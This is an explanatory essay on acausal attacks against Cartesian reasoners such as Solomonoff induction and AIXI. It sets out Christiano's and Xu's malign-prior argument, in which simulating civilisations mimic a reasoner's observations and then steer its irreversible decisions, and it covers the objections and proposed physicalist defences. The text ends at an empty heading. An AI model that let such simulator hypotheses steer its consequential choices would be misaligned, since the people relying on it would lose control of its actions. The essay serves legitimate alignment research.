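# Would a capable general reasoner reach physicalist beliefs and resist acausal attack on its own?

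## What is being asked, and the ideas it rests on

Formal theories of ideal reasoning often describe a reasoner that receives a stream of observations, looks for a rule that could have produced them, and uses that rule to predict the next one. Such a reasoner is called Cartesian, after Descartes' separation of mind from body, because its hypotheses are about its own inputs and outputs and treat it as separate from the world they describe. A physicalist reasoner's hypotheses describe the world from no special viewpoint, and it then has to locate itself in that world as one physical process among many.

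Cartesian reasoners may be vulnerable to an acausal attack, in which agents with no causal contact with a reasoner steer it by making it believe they are simulating it. The attackers run copies of the reasoner on the same observations the original receives, so the reasoner cannot use its observations to work out whether it is the original or a copy. If it concludes that it is probably a copy, it has a reason to do whatever the attackers reward.

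The question is whether a sufficiently capable general reasoner would correct this fault by itself. A general reasoner can form and test theories on any subject, including its own way of reasoning. Without being given the better method, it would have to work out that it is part of the physical world and reason accordingly.

This question combines three others, which can have different answers. The first, discovery, is whether the reasoner would come to know the right theory of how to reason as part of the world. The second, adoption, is whether it would then set its own credences by that theory. The third, protection, is whether doing so would stop the manipulation. A reasoner could know the theory without adopting it, just as a historian of astronomy can compute the position of Mars by Ptolemy's rules without believing that Mars is there. Adoption also doesn't guarantee protection, because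 a reasoner with fully physicalist beliefs could still conclude, on physicalist grounds, that the universe contains a great many simulations of it.

### Priors and evidence

A prior is the set of weights a reasoner gives to hypotheses before it has any evidence. Bayesian updating revises those weights when evidence arrives. The reasoner multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to the evidence, then rescales the weights so that they sum to one.

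*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) describes an urn that holds either only black balls or only white ones. With no other evidence, each hypothesis gets a weight of one half, and the first ball drawn shows which is true. Learning is slower if the alternative to the all-black urn is one with equal numbers of black and white balls, and each ball goes back in after it is drawn. A black draw has probability 1 under the all-black hypothesis and 1/2 under the mixed one, so one black ball raises the probability of the all-black hypothesis from 1/2 to 2/3. Each further black ball doubles the odds in its favor, which reach 1,024 to 1 after ten black balls in a row.

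After ten black balls, a reasoner who began with odds of 1,000 to 1 against the all-black urn ends at only 1,024 to 1,000 in its favor, barely better than even. A reasoner who gave that urn a weight of exactly zero stays at zero no matter how many black balls are drawn.

On another hypothesis, the urn holds only black balls until noon on Friday, when somebody will swap in white ones. Until then, this hypothesis gives every draw the same probability as the plain all-black hypothesis, so updating multiplies both weights by the same number and the ratio between them stays the same. However many balls the reasoner draws before Friday noon, its preference between the two comes entirely from its prior. Much of the dispute over acausal attack concerns pairs of hypotheses like these.

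So the source of the prior matters a good deal. An old suggestion is to give all hypotheses equal weight when nothing favours any of them, but this fails for an infinite list, since equal weights on infinitely many hypotheses cannot sum to one. The result also depends on what one counts. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that, for a thousand draws, a reasoner could spread its belief evenly over the number of black balls or over the possible sequences of colours. Only one sequence is all black, while about 10^300 sequences contain exactly 500 black balls, so a reasoner who weights sequences equally has almost ruled out a thousand blacks before the first draw.

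### The Solomonoff prior

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that covers every computable rule at once. Fix a universal computer, one that can run any program, and write the observations so far as a string x of 0s and 1s. The Solomonoff prior gives that string the weight

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length(p)) over all programs p whose output begins with x.

The length is in bits. The sum counts only programs that would no longer print x if bits were cut from the end, so the same program is not counted again with unused bits added. M(x) is the probability that the computer's output begins with x when its program is a series of fair coin tosses. A program ten bits longer than another is 1,024 times less likely to come up.

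Rathmanner and Hutter derive the bias towards short programs from giving equal weight to all strings of the same length, rather than adding it as an assumption. If every 20-bit string gets a weight of 2^(−20), a program that needs only 10 of those bits works whatever the other 10 are, so it appears 1,024 times and has a total weight of 2^(−10). To predict, the reasoner compares the weights of the two possible continuations of x, which amounts to a weighted vote among all the programs that have got everything right so far.

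What recommends this prior is a property called dominance. Let μ be any computable probability distribution over strings, and let K(μ) be its description length, the number of bits in the shortest program that specifies it. Then for every string x,

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x).

That is, M never gives a string less than a fixed fraction of the probability that μ gives it, however long the string grows, and the fraction depends only on how hard μ is to describe. The proof is short. Consider a weighted sum of all the distributions in a class that includes every computable one, with weight 2^(−K(μ)) on μ. No term in the sum is negative, so the whole is at least as large as any single part. (M equals this weighted sum only up to a constant factor, which the literature usually drops, and the inequality above drops it too.)

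*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) states the same fact in terms of losses. A predictor's loss at each symbol is its surprise, measured in bits. On any sequence, a reasoner that uses the weighted sum accumulates at most K(μ) bits more surprise than one that had used μ from the start. A matching bound applies to plain errors. If the true sequence follows a fixed rule of 1,000 bits, the amounts by which M's probability for each correct next symbol falls short of 1 add up to at most about 693 over all time. M therefore gives the correct symbol less than an even chance at most 1,386 times in an infinite sequence.

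These guarantees are strong but limited in two ways. First, they bound the total error but, as Rathmanner and Hutter note, not the error on any particular prediction, so a reasoner could be right for years and then wrong when it matters most. Second, they cover only observations. A reasoner whose predictions have converged may still divide its weight among programs that describe quite different worlds but produce the same output.

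Sterkenburg objects that the prior depends on the choice of universal computer, and that the ratio between the weights two such choices assign to a given string can be anything. He also questions whether the preference for simplicity matters, since the guarantee of reliable prediction comes from dominance, which a weighted sum has under any positive weights. If he is right, the theorems give a reasoner no basis for preferring one of two equally successful hypotheses, and it would need other grounds for changing its prior.

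Nobody could run the method either. Sterkenburg shows this with a version of an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any predictor a computer could run, you can build a sequence by always choosing a next symbol to which the predictor gave a probability of at most one half. The sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it. Any predictor that learns every computable sequence, as Solomonoff's does, is therefore uncomputable. Writers on the subject use the method as an ideal against which to measure real reasoning.

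### AIXI and the Cartesian boundary

Marcus Hutter's AIXI is an idealised agent that, unlike Solomonoff's predictor, acts as well as observes. Its hypotheses are programs that take in AIXI's actions and return observations and rewards. In each round, AIXI receives an observation and a numerical reward, discards every program that would have returned something different given its past actions, and reweights the rest. It then takes the first step of the plan with the highest expected reward up to some horizon. Only symbols pass between the agent and the environment, and the division between them is called the Cartesian boundary.

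A physical machine has no such boundary. Its surroundings can heat it, cut its power or rewrite its memory, and these changes may not reach it as observations. Critics of AIXI imagine it dropping an anvil on its own hardware out of curiosity, because it can't form a hypothesis in which its experience stops.

A defender can answer that AIXI needs no concept of death to avoid the anvil, because its hypotheses include programs that produce endless darkness at the lowest possible reward. Likewise, if damage to the machine makes "left" come out as "right", AIXI can treat that as another environment, provided the change is computable. This answer is partly right, since a Cartesian reasoner can represent many facts about its body by their effects on its inputs. It is less clear that the reasoner would give such hypotheses enough weight before it first encounters an anvil, because a program that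 switches to permanent darkness takes extra bits to write and the reasoner's past inputs may not favour it. AIXI also cannot describe itself in full, because all its hypotheses are computable and AIXI is not.

AIXI also shows that an agent can discover physicalism without adopting it. Some of the programs AIXI considers describe worlds with physicists and philosophers, and from their books it could learn to predict what a physicalist would say about any case. But its prior would not change, because the definition of AIXI fixes it. A general reasoner might be able to change its own prior.

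### Bridge rules

Suppose a reasoner's only sense is a camera, and it has somehow found the true laws of physics. Those laws describe fields, charges and positions, but the reasoner receives a grid of numbers. Knowing where every particle is would not be enough to predict any of those numbers. The reasoner also needs to know that a certain chip in a certain place is its camera, and that the number in row 12, column 40 rises with the light falling on the matching patch of the chip. A statement like this, which translates physical states into the reasoner's observations, is called a bridge rule. The reasoner needs another bridge rule for its actions, such as that writing a 1 in some register closes a switch and turns a wheel.

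A reasoner can doubt its bridge rule like anything else. If the camera's picture dims by half, the lamps may be failing or there may be dust on the lens. The first explanation changes the reasoner's account of the room, and the second changes its bridge rule. Wiping the lens would show which is right. Often no such test is available, and the reasoner has to weigh a complication in its physics against a complication in its bridge rule. If it insists on the simplest possible rule, it will conclude that the world is made of pixels, but if it allows rules of any complexity, it can hold that the universe is a single pebble, with a very long rule that turns the pebble into every picture the camera has taken.

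A Cartesian reasoner can match a physicalist one's predictions here. One of its hypotheses is a program that computes the physics, finds the camera, allows for the dust and prints the right numbers. The bridge rule is part of that program's code and adds to its length. The hypothesis still differs in form from a physicalist one, which identifies the reasoner's own thinking with something that happens in the world. The Cartesian program only has to print one observer's readings and need not make that identification. A physicalist therefore treats a change to the chip that does the thinking as a change to the thinking itself.

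### Naturalised induction

Naturalised induction is the problem of how a reasoner should learn about a world that it is physically part of. In the wiki entry *Naturalized Induction*, Bensinger and others ask for an algorithm that generalises accurately from data while treating itself, its data and its hypotheses as reducible to the physical things it believes in. The name dates from 2013 and 2014, when Bensinger set out the problem in a sequence of posts. He and his colleagues worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the theory of advanced AI, and they posed the problem for the designers of such systems.

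The entry breaks the problem into parts. Some concern format, such as what kind of mathematical object a hypothesis should be and how exotic a universe the reasoner should be able to conceive. Two others bear directly on acausal attack. The reasoner needs a sensible prior over bridge rules and a way to account for its own existence when the world may contain several copies of it. An attacker who runs simulations creates the situation in which both matter.

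Bensinger describes work for a designer, who chooses the form of the hypotheses and the prior before the reasoner starts. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, the formal theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, is an attempt at that work. The question is whether a general reasoner could do the same work on itself, unaided, starting from a prior that the designer got wrong.

### Physicalism about hypotheses

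In philosophy, physicalism usually means the thesis that everything is physical, including conscious experience. Here it means a way of forming hypotheses, which leaves that thesis open. A philosopher who believes that experience is something over and above the brain, but expects an anaesthetic to interrupt hers, reasons as a physicalist in this sense because she treats her own perceiving and thinking as depending on processes in the world that her hypotheses describe. Conversely, AIXI could put nearly all its weight on a program that computes a purely material universe and remain Cartesian, because its hypothesis would still be a program for printing AIXI's inputs. A physicalist reasoner also need not believe current physics, but it would have to locate itself in whatever the world turned out to consist of, even if no physicist has yet imagined it.

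## How a simulation could mislead a capable reasoner

A Cartesian reasoner's bridge rule makes its program longer, and every extra bit halves the program's weight. In 2016, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that agents in another universe could supply the reasoner's camera readings through a shorter program, and that a reasoner using the Solomonoff prior could end up trusting them. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) expands the argument with examples and answers to objections.

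### The steps of the attack

Xu starts by imagining a version of the programming language Python in which you have to type every letter ten times, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write almost any program is then to put ordinary Python inside quotation marks and add one command, with its letters repeated, that runs the quoted text. If this language had a safety feature that ordinary Python lacks, nearly all the shortest programs would bypass it. Similarly, the shortest program for a string of observations may produce them indirectly, in a way the reasoner's designer never intended.

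Suppose a reasoner uses the Solomonoff prior to predict what a woman will type next. One program simulates her and her room, another simulates the whole Earth, and a third simulates the universe from its beginning and then reads off her keystrokes. The third may well be the shortest, although it requires the most computation, because the prior ignores running time and the universe probably had a simpler initial state than the Earth did. It still needs long instructions for finding her keyboard. Other programs compute a quite different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours, and print whatever those inhabitants write in some easily described place.

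Such a program can be short. In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on, and this simple rule produces complicated behaviour. Programs for it take between 6 and 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu uses the lowest figure because attackers will do best against reasoners whose universal computer happens to suit the attackers. He adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for a rule that reads out data, for a total of 16 bytes, or 128 bits. The 8 bytes are a guess based on the size of small patterns that grow or copy themselves. For the whole program, he allows a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes.

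If the universe runs for long enough, agents may evolve in it and spread until they control much of it. They study their physics and find that it is simple. They can then infer that a short program computes their universe, and that this program has a high weight in the Solomonoff prior. They can influence the predictions of anyone who uses that prior by controlling the places where a short program would read out data.

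They next work out which predictions matter in other universes. They simulate those universes, or reason about them, to look for reasoners who will use the Solomonoff prior to make decisions with large consequences. They choose one and work out what it will observe.

Then the agents write those observations where a short program can locate them. In the Game of Life, this might be a cell that was on at the start, read at regular intervals after some enormous number of steps. The delay adds little to the program's length, because some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. The agents can also write the same data in many places.

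Updating has not counted against the program, because it has predicted every observation correctly so far. It resembles the hypothesis that somebody will swap the balls in the urn at noon on Friday, except that the attackers choose the moment. They wait until the victim faces a decision it can't reverse, then make the program predict something false. In Xu's example, a reasoner is deciding which program to write and run next. A false prediction could lead it to run one that serves the attackers, or even one that recreates them in the victim's universe. The next observation may expose the false prediction, but only after the reasoner has started running the attackers' chosen program.

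The simulation's program doesn't need an extra instruction to predict correctly and then depart from the truth, because the departure follows from what the agents want. The program contains only their universe's laws, its initial state and the rule for reading out data. The hypothesis is still less probable if few civilisations would behave this way. If only one in 1,000 would, its probability falls by a factor of 1,000, or about 10 bits.

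### The anthropic advantage

The attackers can ignore any string of observations on which no important decision depends. This gives them a head start, which Christiano and Xu call the anthropic update.

Suppose the attackers choose at random among a quadrillion strings worth attacking, across all the universes they care about. The chance that they imitate any particular string is then 1 in 10^15, which adds about 50 bits to the malign hypothesis's description length. The honest program can't restrict itself to strings worth attacking, so it has to specify one camera among everything in its universe, most of which matters to nobody.

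No method of prediction can beat the Solomonoff prior on every string, so the attackers must predict badly somewhere, and they choose strings where bad predictions do them no harm. Xu tries to estimate how much they gain from this choice. The length of a program depends on the universal computer that runs it, so the attackers concentrate on reasoners whose computer gives the attackers' own universe a short description. He guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses such a computer, which would give the attackers an advantage of 20 to 30 bits. If one decision in 1,000 is important, they gain another 10 bits.

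Xu also points out that a reasoner facing such a decision would have at least a megabyte of information behind it, so the 10 to 1,000 bytes for the attackers' universe is small by comparison. This does little to show which hypothesis the reasoner would favor, because the malign hypothesis competes with the true one, which also compresses the observations. Any incompressible part of the megabyte lengthens both hypotheses.

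The advantage also depends on the attackers knowing which universal computer their victim uses. Xu suggests that a designer could base the choice of computer on fine details of history, so that attackers would have to simulate that history very precisely to learn which one was chosen. This might deter some attackers, but not those with computing power to spare.

### A worked example

Suppose the two hypotheses have the following costs in bits. The numbers are only illustrative.

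| Part of the hypothesis | True | Malign |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and initial state of the universe | 400 | 450 |
| Bridge rule, or rule for reading out the data | 300 | 100 |
| Choice of target | none | 50 |
| Total | 700 | 600 |

The malign hypothesis is 100 bits shorter, so the prior favours it by 2^100 to 1, or about 10^30 to 1. Both hypotheses fit everything the reasoner has observed, and more observations of the same kind would not change the odds. A rule of acting only when nearly certain would not help, because the reasoner is already nearly certain of the malign hypothesis.

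The attackers succeed here even though their universe is more complicated than the victim's. Their physics takes 50 more bits to describe, but their hypothesis needs only 150 bits for a read-out and a choice of target, while the true hypothesis needs 300 bits for a bridge rule. If the bridge rule also took only 150 bits, the true hypothesis would be favored by 2^50 to 1.

The 50 bits for the target are the most doubtful entry. The attackers have to pick out the victim's universe as well as its camera, and in this example that universe takes 400 bits to describe. 50 bits are enough only if almost none of the universes with descriptions that long contain anyone worth attacking. With 2^150 worthwhile targets instead of 2^50, the two hypotheses would tie. Settling this would require counting the likely attackers and the likely targets among programs of each length, and neither Christiano nor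 Xu has a way to do that.

Xu argues that attackers with different aims would not necessarily cancel each other out, because weights fall so steeply with length that the simplest interested civilisation will often dominate. Xu adds that if 100 civilisations were equally well placed, each could attack with a probability of 1 per cent and get a hundredth of the gains without competing. This would require them to coordinate without ever communicating, which is a strong assumption.

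### Kosoy's three conditions

Xu regards the Solomonoff prior as a strange way to reason, and concludes that the attack may not matter in the real world because the prior is so hard to compute. Vanessa Kosoy disagrees in a review of his post. In her view the attack threatens any reasoner that has a bias towards simple explanations, is Cartesian and has enough reasoning power to do metacosmology. Metacosmology is her name for the study of which universes and minds are possible and what those minds would want. (Later writers have offered versions of the attack that do without the Solomonoff prior altogether.)

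A bias towards simplicity lets a shorter malign hypothesis beat a longer true one. Kosoy thinks any powerful reasoner needs such a bias to generalise from what it has seen. If the reasoner is Cartesian, its hypotheses must also include a bridge rule, and the malign hypothesis is shorter because its bridge rule takes fewer bits. A real reasoner lacks the unlimited computing power to run another universe and see what its inhabitants do, but it might use metacosmology to work out in general terms what kinds of civilisation arise in simple universes and which of them would run simulations.

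Greater ability therefore makes a Cartesian reasoner more vulnerable, at least at first, because a less capable one never thinks of the attackers. Kosoy considers it dangerous to rely on this protection because it disappears as the reasoner improves. She expects any robust defence to require getting rid of Cartesianism.

She illustrates the attack with an allegory. You wake without memories in a chalk circle, surrounded by seven wizards. Their leader, El'Azar, addresses you as the Holy One and says they summoned you to save their world. A careless spell has weakened the fabric of the cosmos, and creatures from the Abyss are about to break through. You are extremely intelligent, and you find that you want to help whoever summoned you. You soon understand the laws of this world better than its scholars do, and the repair looks easy.

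You still wonder why you are the Holy One, rather than El'Azar, a milkmaid in a nearby village or a clump of water in the sea. The laws of the world don't explain this. Since you are a Cartesian reasoner, you want a theory that explains your own observations, and those depend on who you are. So you take up metacosmology and discover that many simple universes contain civilisations that would want to simulate a world like this one. They would concentrate on the Holy One's point of view and record it in the simplest features of their universe that they could control. This does little to explain the laws around you, but it explains very well why you are the Holy One. You conclude that the simulators are your true summoners, and you set out to give them what they want.

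Kosoy adds another ending, in which you use your estimate of what the simulators want to predict how they will change the simulation, and so expect the world to depart from its apparent laws. In the first ending, the attackers exploit the reasoner's goal, which was loose enough to fit them as well as El'Azar. The attack in the second can work however precise the goal is, because the attackers change what the reasoner expects its actions to bring about.

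The belief also depends on the reasoner's point of view. The milkmaid lives in the same world and could learn everything the Holy One knows about its laws, but the argument gives her much less reason to think that anyone is simulating her. Nothing important depends on her decisions, so attackers would have no reason to target her. If she did accept the argument, she might infer different simulators with different wishes. Two Cartesian reasoners could therefore share all their evidence about the world and still disagree about what kind of world it is.

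Kosoy presents all this informally and leaves the formal analysis for later. The usual theorems assume that one of the reasoner's hypotheses is exactly right, but a reasoner that thinks about whole universes can't represent any universe exactly.

### Could the attackers hit their target?

Michael Cohen accepts that agents would exist inside many of the programs in the Solomonoff prior, but he denies that malign hypotheses make up most of it. Much of his argument is about what those agents could know. He pictures the program as a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. The agents' universe exists on the machine's work tapes, and the machine writes its predictions on a separate output tape, which it never reads. Nothing on the output tape can affect the agents' universe, so the agents could not find out by experiment which part of their world, if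 any, the machine is copying to that tape.

They also don't know the code. For every machine that prints a 1 in certain circumstances, there is an equally likely machine that prints a 0. Cohen gives an example with 80 output instructions, each of which might print a 0, print a 1 or do nothing. That allows 3^80 sets of instructions (about 127 bits). The agents have no reason to favour any of them, so intelligence doesn't help them guess the right one.

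If the agents believe that somebody is running their universe to make predictions, they can infer that its output has matched the data so far. Cohen thinks this gives them a reason to change nothing. A false prediction would end the simulation for only a slim chance of influencing a world they will never see, and most of their fellow citizens would surely object.

Christiano replies that the attackers can succeed without knowing how the output works, as long as they are more likely than the honest program to hit on a working output rule. The honest program is unlikely to hit on one too, because its data might be the magnetisation of a small patch of a hard drive on a moving planet, and nobody chose that patch to be easy for a short program to find. The attackers can choose places that are. In his example, a fraction 2^(−1000) of all output rules read the camera on Earth, while 2^(−600) of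 them read the highest-energy events in the universe. Agents who control those events then have an advantage of 400 bits, even though they are almost certainly wrong about any particular machine. The symmetry between 0 and 1 makes no difference, because it halves the weight of both hypotheses.

He also rejects the idea that the attackers would give up a simulation that is going well. They would target programs that have not yet printed anything, for instance by triggering the output with a signal that never occurs naturally. The honest program also has to wait for somebody to build the camera before it can begin.

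The attack also does not require a whole civilisation to devote itself to the task. If there is a 1 per cent chance that a civilisation makes the attempt, its hypothesis loses only about 7 bits. A malign hypothesis 1,000 times as probable as the true one has 99.9 per cent of their combined weight, and it still has 99.8 per cent if its probability is halved.

This seems to answer the argument from ignorance, because what the attackers don't know about the output handicaps the camera at least as much. But it doesn't answer another of Cohen's arguments. If restricting attention to important strings saves so many bits, a program could do this by sampling strings from the Solomonoff prior and keeping only those on which important decisions depend. This program would have the anthropic advantage but contain no agents who could betray anyone.

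Cohen roughly estimated 18 bits for agents to emerge, 18 for the output not to have started too early, 40 for the agents to guess correctly how to control it, 15 for them to decide to imitate important strings, and 5 for them to plan to betray the user. The total is 96 bits, against 30 for the harmless program, which has no agents, so the harmless program is favored by 2^66 to 1. He later cut the 40 to 25, which reduces the lead to 51 bits. But he was very uncertain, and his range for the harmless program alone ran from 18 to 100 bits.

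Christiano disagrees, and thinks a program that looks for a deliberate signal is simpler than one that looks for important decisions. The program only has to define the signal, which the agents will make as easy to define as they can, instead of defining an important decision. He finds it hard to think of a search for important decisions without a simpler counterpart that agents could exploit. Cohen thinks the two searches differ by perhaps 8 to 15 bits, and points out that the program for finding signals must also choose between several of them and turn the chosen one into a string.

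Nobody has written either program, so their lengths are a matter of judgement. If Cohen is right, a Cartesian reasoner might still prefer an odd hypothesis to the true one, but the odd hypothesis would keep predicting correctly.

Christiano has different doubts about the argument. Attackers would arise late in the history of a large universe, where a short program could read from many other places instead of theirs. They may also lack a motive. The victim usually only reasons about their universe and doesn't run it, so the attackers would have to care how their conduct affects the conclusions of someone who is thinking about them. He grants that the whole argument fails if no civilisation acts for that reason.

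### The limit on total error

John Wentworth raised a different objection, based on the guarantee that a Solomonoff reasoner's total surprise exceeds that of the true distribution μ by at most K(μ) bits, however many malign hypotheses its prior contains. Attackers' hypotheses lose weight whenever the attackers lie, so they can't keep lasting influence over a computable world. Wentworth concludes that a reasoner will be rid of them if it sees enough data before anyone relies on it, though nobody can compute how much is enough.

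In the worked example, the true hypothesis takes 700 bits to specify. Suppose that it determines every observation, and that the attackers lie when the odds are 2^100 to 1 in their favour. The reasoner then gives the true observation a probability of about 2^(−100), which is 100 bits of surprise. When that observation arrives, the malign hypothesis's probability drops to zero. Other attackers may still deceive the reasoner, but its total surprise is at most 700 bits, so this can happen at most seven times at this size, however long the sequence.

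A single betrayal may be enough to do serious harm, because the bound limits the number of large errors but not the damage each can cause. Seven bad forecasts in a reasoner's whole career hardly matter if it is predicting tomorrow's rain, but they matter a great deal if it is deciding whether to start a machine that nobody can switch off. Collecting more data before the decision doesn't help much, because attackers who know which decision they want to influence can predict correctly until it comes. Waiting adds almost nothing to the length of their program, while each further observation takes the victim time and effort.

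The bound shows that the danger lies in important decisions where nobody can check the answer first or repair the damage afterwards. If every important decision gets prompt feedback and there is time to recover from a mistake, attackers can do only limited harm before they lose their weight. Training on past cases could also remove them, provided somebody knows the right answer in every kind of case the attackers could recognise.

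Wentworth also points out that the guarantee covers only worlds that a program can compute, which excludes any world that contains a Solomonoff reasoner or responds to its predictions. AIXI has this problem because its future observations depend on its actions. A prediction that would otherwise be false might then come true because the reasoner made it. If the attackers predict that a bank will fail, and the reasoner's forecast starts a run on the bank, the observations match their prediction and they keep all their weight. Wentworth concludes that the danger comes from the reasoner's surroundings as well as its prior.

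### Could the attackers compute what they need?

The same fact about computability counts against the attackers. A program computes their universe, so they can't build a machine there that computes the Solomonoff prior, which is uncomputable. They can't calculate what a true Solomonoff reasoner would predict or how much weight their own hypothesis has in its prior. They also wouldn't find such a reasoner by simulating other universes, because no computable universe contains one. Attackers who understood this might conclude that there is no such reasoner to attack.

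According to Xu, the motive could also disappear if every civilisation concluded that the Solomonoff prior is unsafe and refused to use it, because nobody would then gain anything by influencing it. This protection fails if a civilisation with a great deal of computing power starts making decisions with a close approximation of the prior before it has thought about the danger.

The attackers don't need the exact numbers, however. The length of their hypothesis determines its weight, whether or not they can calculate that weight. The attack requires them to reproduce the victim's observations and predict roughly how it will respond to a false one. If the victim is in a computable universe, they could do both by simulation. They could also prove general facts about the prior, much as mathematicians prove theorems about other uncomputable objects.

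The attackers' most likely victims are reasoners that approximate the prior or reason abstractly about what it would favour. Christiano says he has such cases in mind, and the Holy One is one of them. These reasoners can exist in computable universes, where attackers could find them. The computability objection therefore applies mainly to the ideal Solomonoff reasoner, which nobody can build.

Attackers must still devote resources to this computation that they could use for other things. Xu replies that they need to do the computation only once to influence many universes, and that some universes may have far more computing power than others. A prior that penalised long running times as well as long programs might weaken the attack, since a universe must run for a very long time before its inhabitants can carry it out. But a program that computes our physics from the beginning would also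 have to run for a very long time. Kosoy expects the attack to survive such a penalty.

A limited reasoner would have to reach the malign hypothesis by argument, because it could not find it by trying programs one after another. If every atom in the observable universe tested one program per Planck time (about 10^(−43) seconds) for 10^110 years, and each test took a single step, they would get through only the programs of up to roughly 800 bits. The 600-bit hypothesis in the worked example falls inside this limit only because the example uses small numbers. The argument would need to establish that simple universes produce civilisations, that some of these would simulate the reasoner, that their program is shorter than the true one, and what they want the reasoner to do. For an ideal Solomonoff reasoner, the odds of 2^100 to 1 follow from the program lengths alone. A reasoner that can only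 estimate those lengths also has to allow for mistakes in its argument, and a one-in-a-million chance of a mistake would matter far more than the 10^(−30) probability that those odds leave for the true program.

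## The case that a capable reasoner would work it out

A limited reasoner can fall for an acausal attack only if it is good at thinking about universes, the minds in them and its own place among them. One might expect a reasoner with those abilities to notice what is wrong with its method. The full argument that it would has four premises.

1. There is a correct way for a reasoner to learn about a world of which it is a part, and reasoning can find it.
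2. Any reasoner capable enough to fall for an acausal attack is also capable enough to find this method, and would find it before the attack succeeded.
3. A reasoner that found the method would adopt it.
4. A reasoner that had adopted it would not let the attackers steer it.

Therefore, any reasoner capable enough to fall for an acausal attack would come to hold physicalist beliefs and resist the attack without help.

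Premise 2 answers the question of discovery, premise 3 the question of adoption, and premise 4 the question of protection. The timing in premise 2 matters because the attackers may need only one irreversible decision. Most of the arguments for the conclusion support the first two premises, and premise 4 has the least support.

### A problem with an answer

The simplest argument is that if the problem of naturalised induction has a solution, a good enough general reasoner should be able to find it, just as it could find the proof of a hard theorem. This supports premise 1 and the part of premise 2 about ability.

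Kosoy and Appel's theory is some evidence that there is an answer. Kosoy outlined it in episode 14 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2022). In this theory, the reasoner knows its own program, and its hypotheses describe the universe from a bird's-eye view. It searches each hypothetical universe for places where its program is running, and it should expect to observe the inputs the program receives there. To decide whether a universe runs the program on a given input, the reasoner asks whether the physical world would be different if the program gave a different output on that input. For example, to check whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, it compares the world in which it would raise its left hand on seeing one with the world in which it would raise its right. If the two worlds differ physically, the hypothesis predicts a red room.

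But there may be more than one such answer. In this theory, a universe with ten identical copies of the reasoner counts no more than a universe with one, while some people think the reasoner is ten times as likely to be in the first. Kosoy doubts that anyone can count copies at all. Two servers in separate rooms look like two copies, but it is hard to say how many there are in one computer that calculates every byte twice to catch errors. Whether copies count matters a lot if attackers can run a trillion simulations. If neither logic nor evidence can settle the question, the reasoner has to choose a method, and premise 1 is too strong. A weaker premise might be enough, namely that the reasoner can find out that the Cartesian method is worse than the physicalist alternatives.

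The reasoner also needs a reason to start looking. Kosoy describes two oddities of Cartesian reasoning that could give it one. In the first, somebody throws a towel over the reasoner's camera and every pixel goes black. The reasoner has to consider the hypothesis that ordinary physics holds until all the pixels are black, and then a constant of nature changes. Adding this exception makes the hypothesis's program only slightly longer, because "all pixels black" is a short description of the reasoner's inputs. A physicist would dismiss the hypothesis at once, because a dark picture on one camera takes a very complicated description in terms of particles, and it would be bizarre for a law of nature to depend on it.

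The second oddity concerns origins. People find the theory of evolution more credible because it explains why they exist, and they use the theory to make other predictions. According to Kosoy, a Cartesian reasoner can't do this because it defines everything in terms of its own experiences, so it can't make sense of anything that happened before they began.

But these oddities might not trouble a Cartesian reasoner. The towel hypothesis looks contrived only by a physicist's standard of simplicity, and the reasoner uses a different one. After a towel had covered its camera a few times, it would have learnt that physics still holds when the camera is dark, but it need not conclude anything about its prior. A general reasoner has a better chance of questioning its prior, since it can ask why physicists never needed to cover a camera to rule out the towel hypothesis.

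### Recognising oneself as the target

Another argument is that the ability that exposes a reasoner to the attack also lets it discover the fault in its prior. To fall for the attack, the reasoner has to work out what the attackers want, which requires modelling them in some detail. Their plan depends on the reasoner's prior penalising the true hypothesis for its long bridge rule. A reasoner that understood why anyone would simulate it would therefore understand that the attackers had chosen it for this weakness. If this is right, it supports premise 2, including the claim about timing.

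The argument is weaker than it looks, because learning that it is a target doesn't show the reasoner that its belief is false. The malign hypothesis implies that somebody is simulating the reasoner to exploit its prior, so if the reasoner works out that it would make an excellent target, it has a further reason to accept that hypothesis. It can also understand exactly how its prior produced the belief without changing that prior.

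The attack may also be easier to discover than the correct method. The attack needs only a rough idea of which civilisations arise and what they want, while the correct method may need a new branch of mathematics. Human researchers posed the problem of naturalised induction before Christiano described the attack in 2016, but Kosoy and Appel did not publish their answer until late 2021.

Perhaps the reasoner could instead use its knowledge to refuse to cooperate. A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, an essay by a former sceptic about the attack, compares the possibility that the reasoner is in the real world with the possibility that attackers are simulating all its observations. The attackers will run the simulation only if they expect it to influence the reasoner. If the reasoner's policy is to ignore them, they have no motive, so the probability that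 they are simulating it falls to zero. A reasoner could then protect itself with a policy of never giving in, much as a person who never pays ransoms gives kidnappers no reason to take her.

Another commenter replied that a reasoner needs beliefs about its situation before it can choose a policy, and those beliefs come from its prior. To the reasoner, a malign hypothesis seems like an ordinary belief about the world. It might expect most of its available actions to lead to disaster, for example. It can't decide to disregard its beliefs on the ground that they are malign, because that is also a belief and must come from its prior too.

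The two did not reach agreement. The reply is convincing for a reasoner that only receives predictions from its prior and cannot see where they came from. It is less convincing for a reasoner that reached the malign hypothesis by argument, since that reasoner can inspect the step about the attackers' motives. But refusal works only if the attackers correctly predict the reasoner's policy, and if some of them would run the simulation anyway, its probability should be above zero. Refusal also leaves the Cartesian prior in place, so it would not make the reasoner a physicalist even if it succeeded.

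A third commenter on the essay thinks the problem will not arise for real superintelligent systems, because they will not begin with a fixed prior. The commenter expects the first ones to reason loosely, with a lot of common sense, and to ignore such attacks for the same reasons people do. Before later ones formalise their reasoning, they will reinvent every human thought experiment, including this one, and so will choose something better than the Solomonoff prior. This argument supports both discovery and adoption, but only for a reasoner that has not yet committed to a prior. The commenter also warns that agents could exploit any prior, not just Solomonoff's, that gives their universes a few orders of magnitude too much weight.

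### Already among the hypotheses

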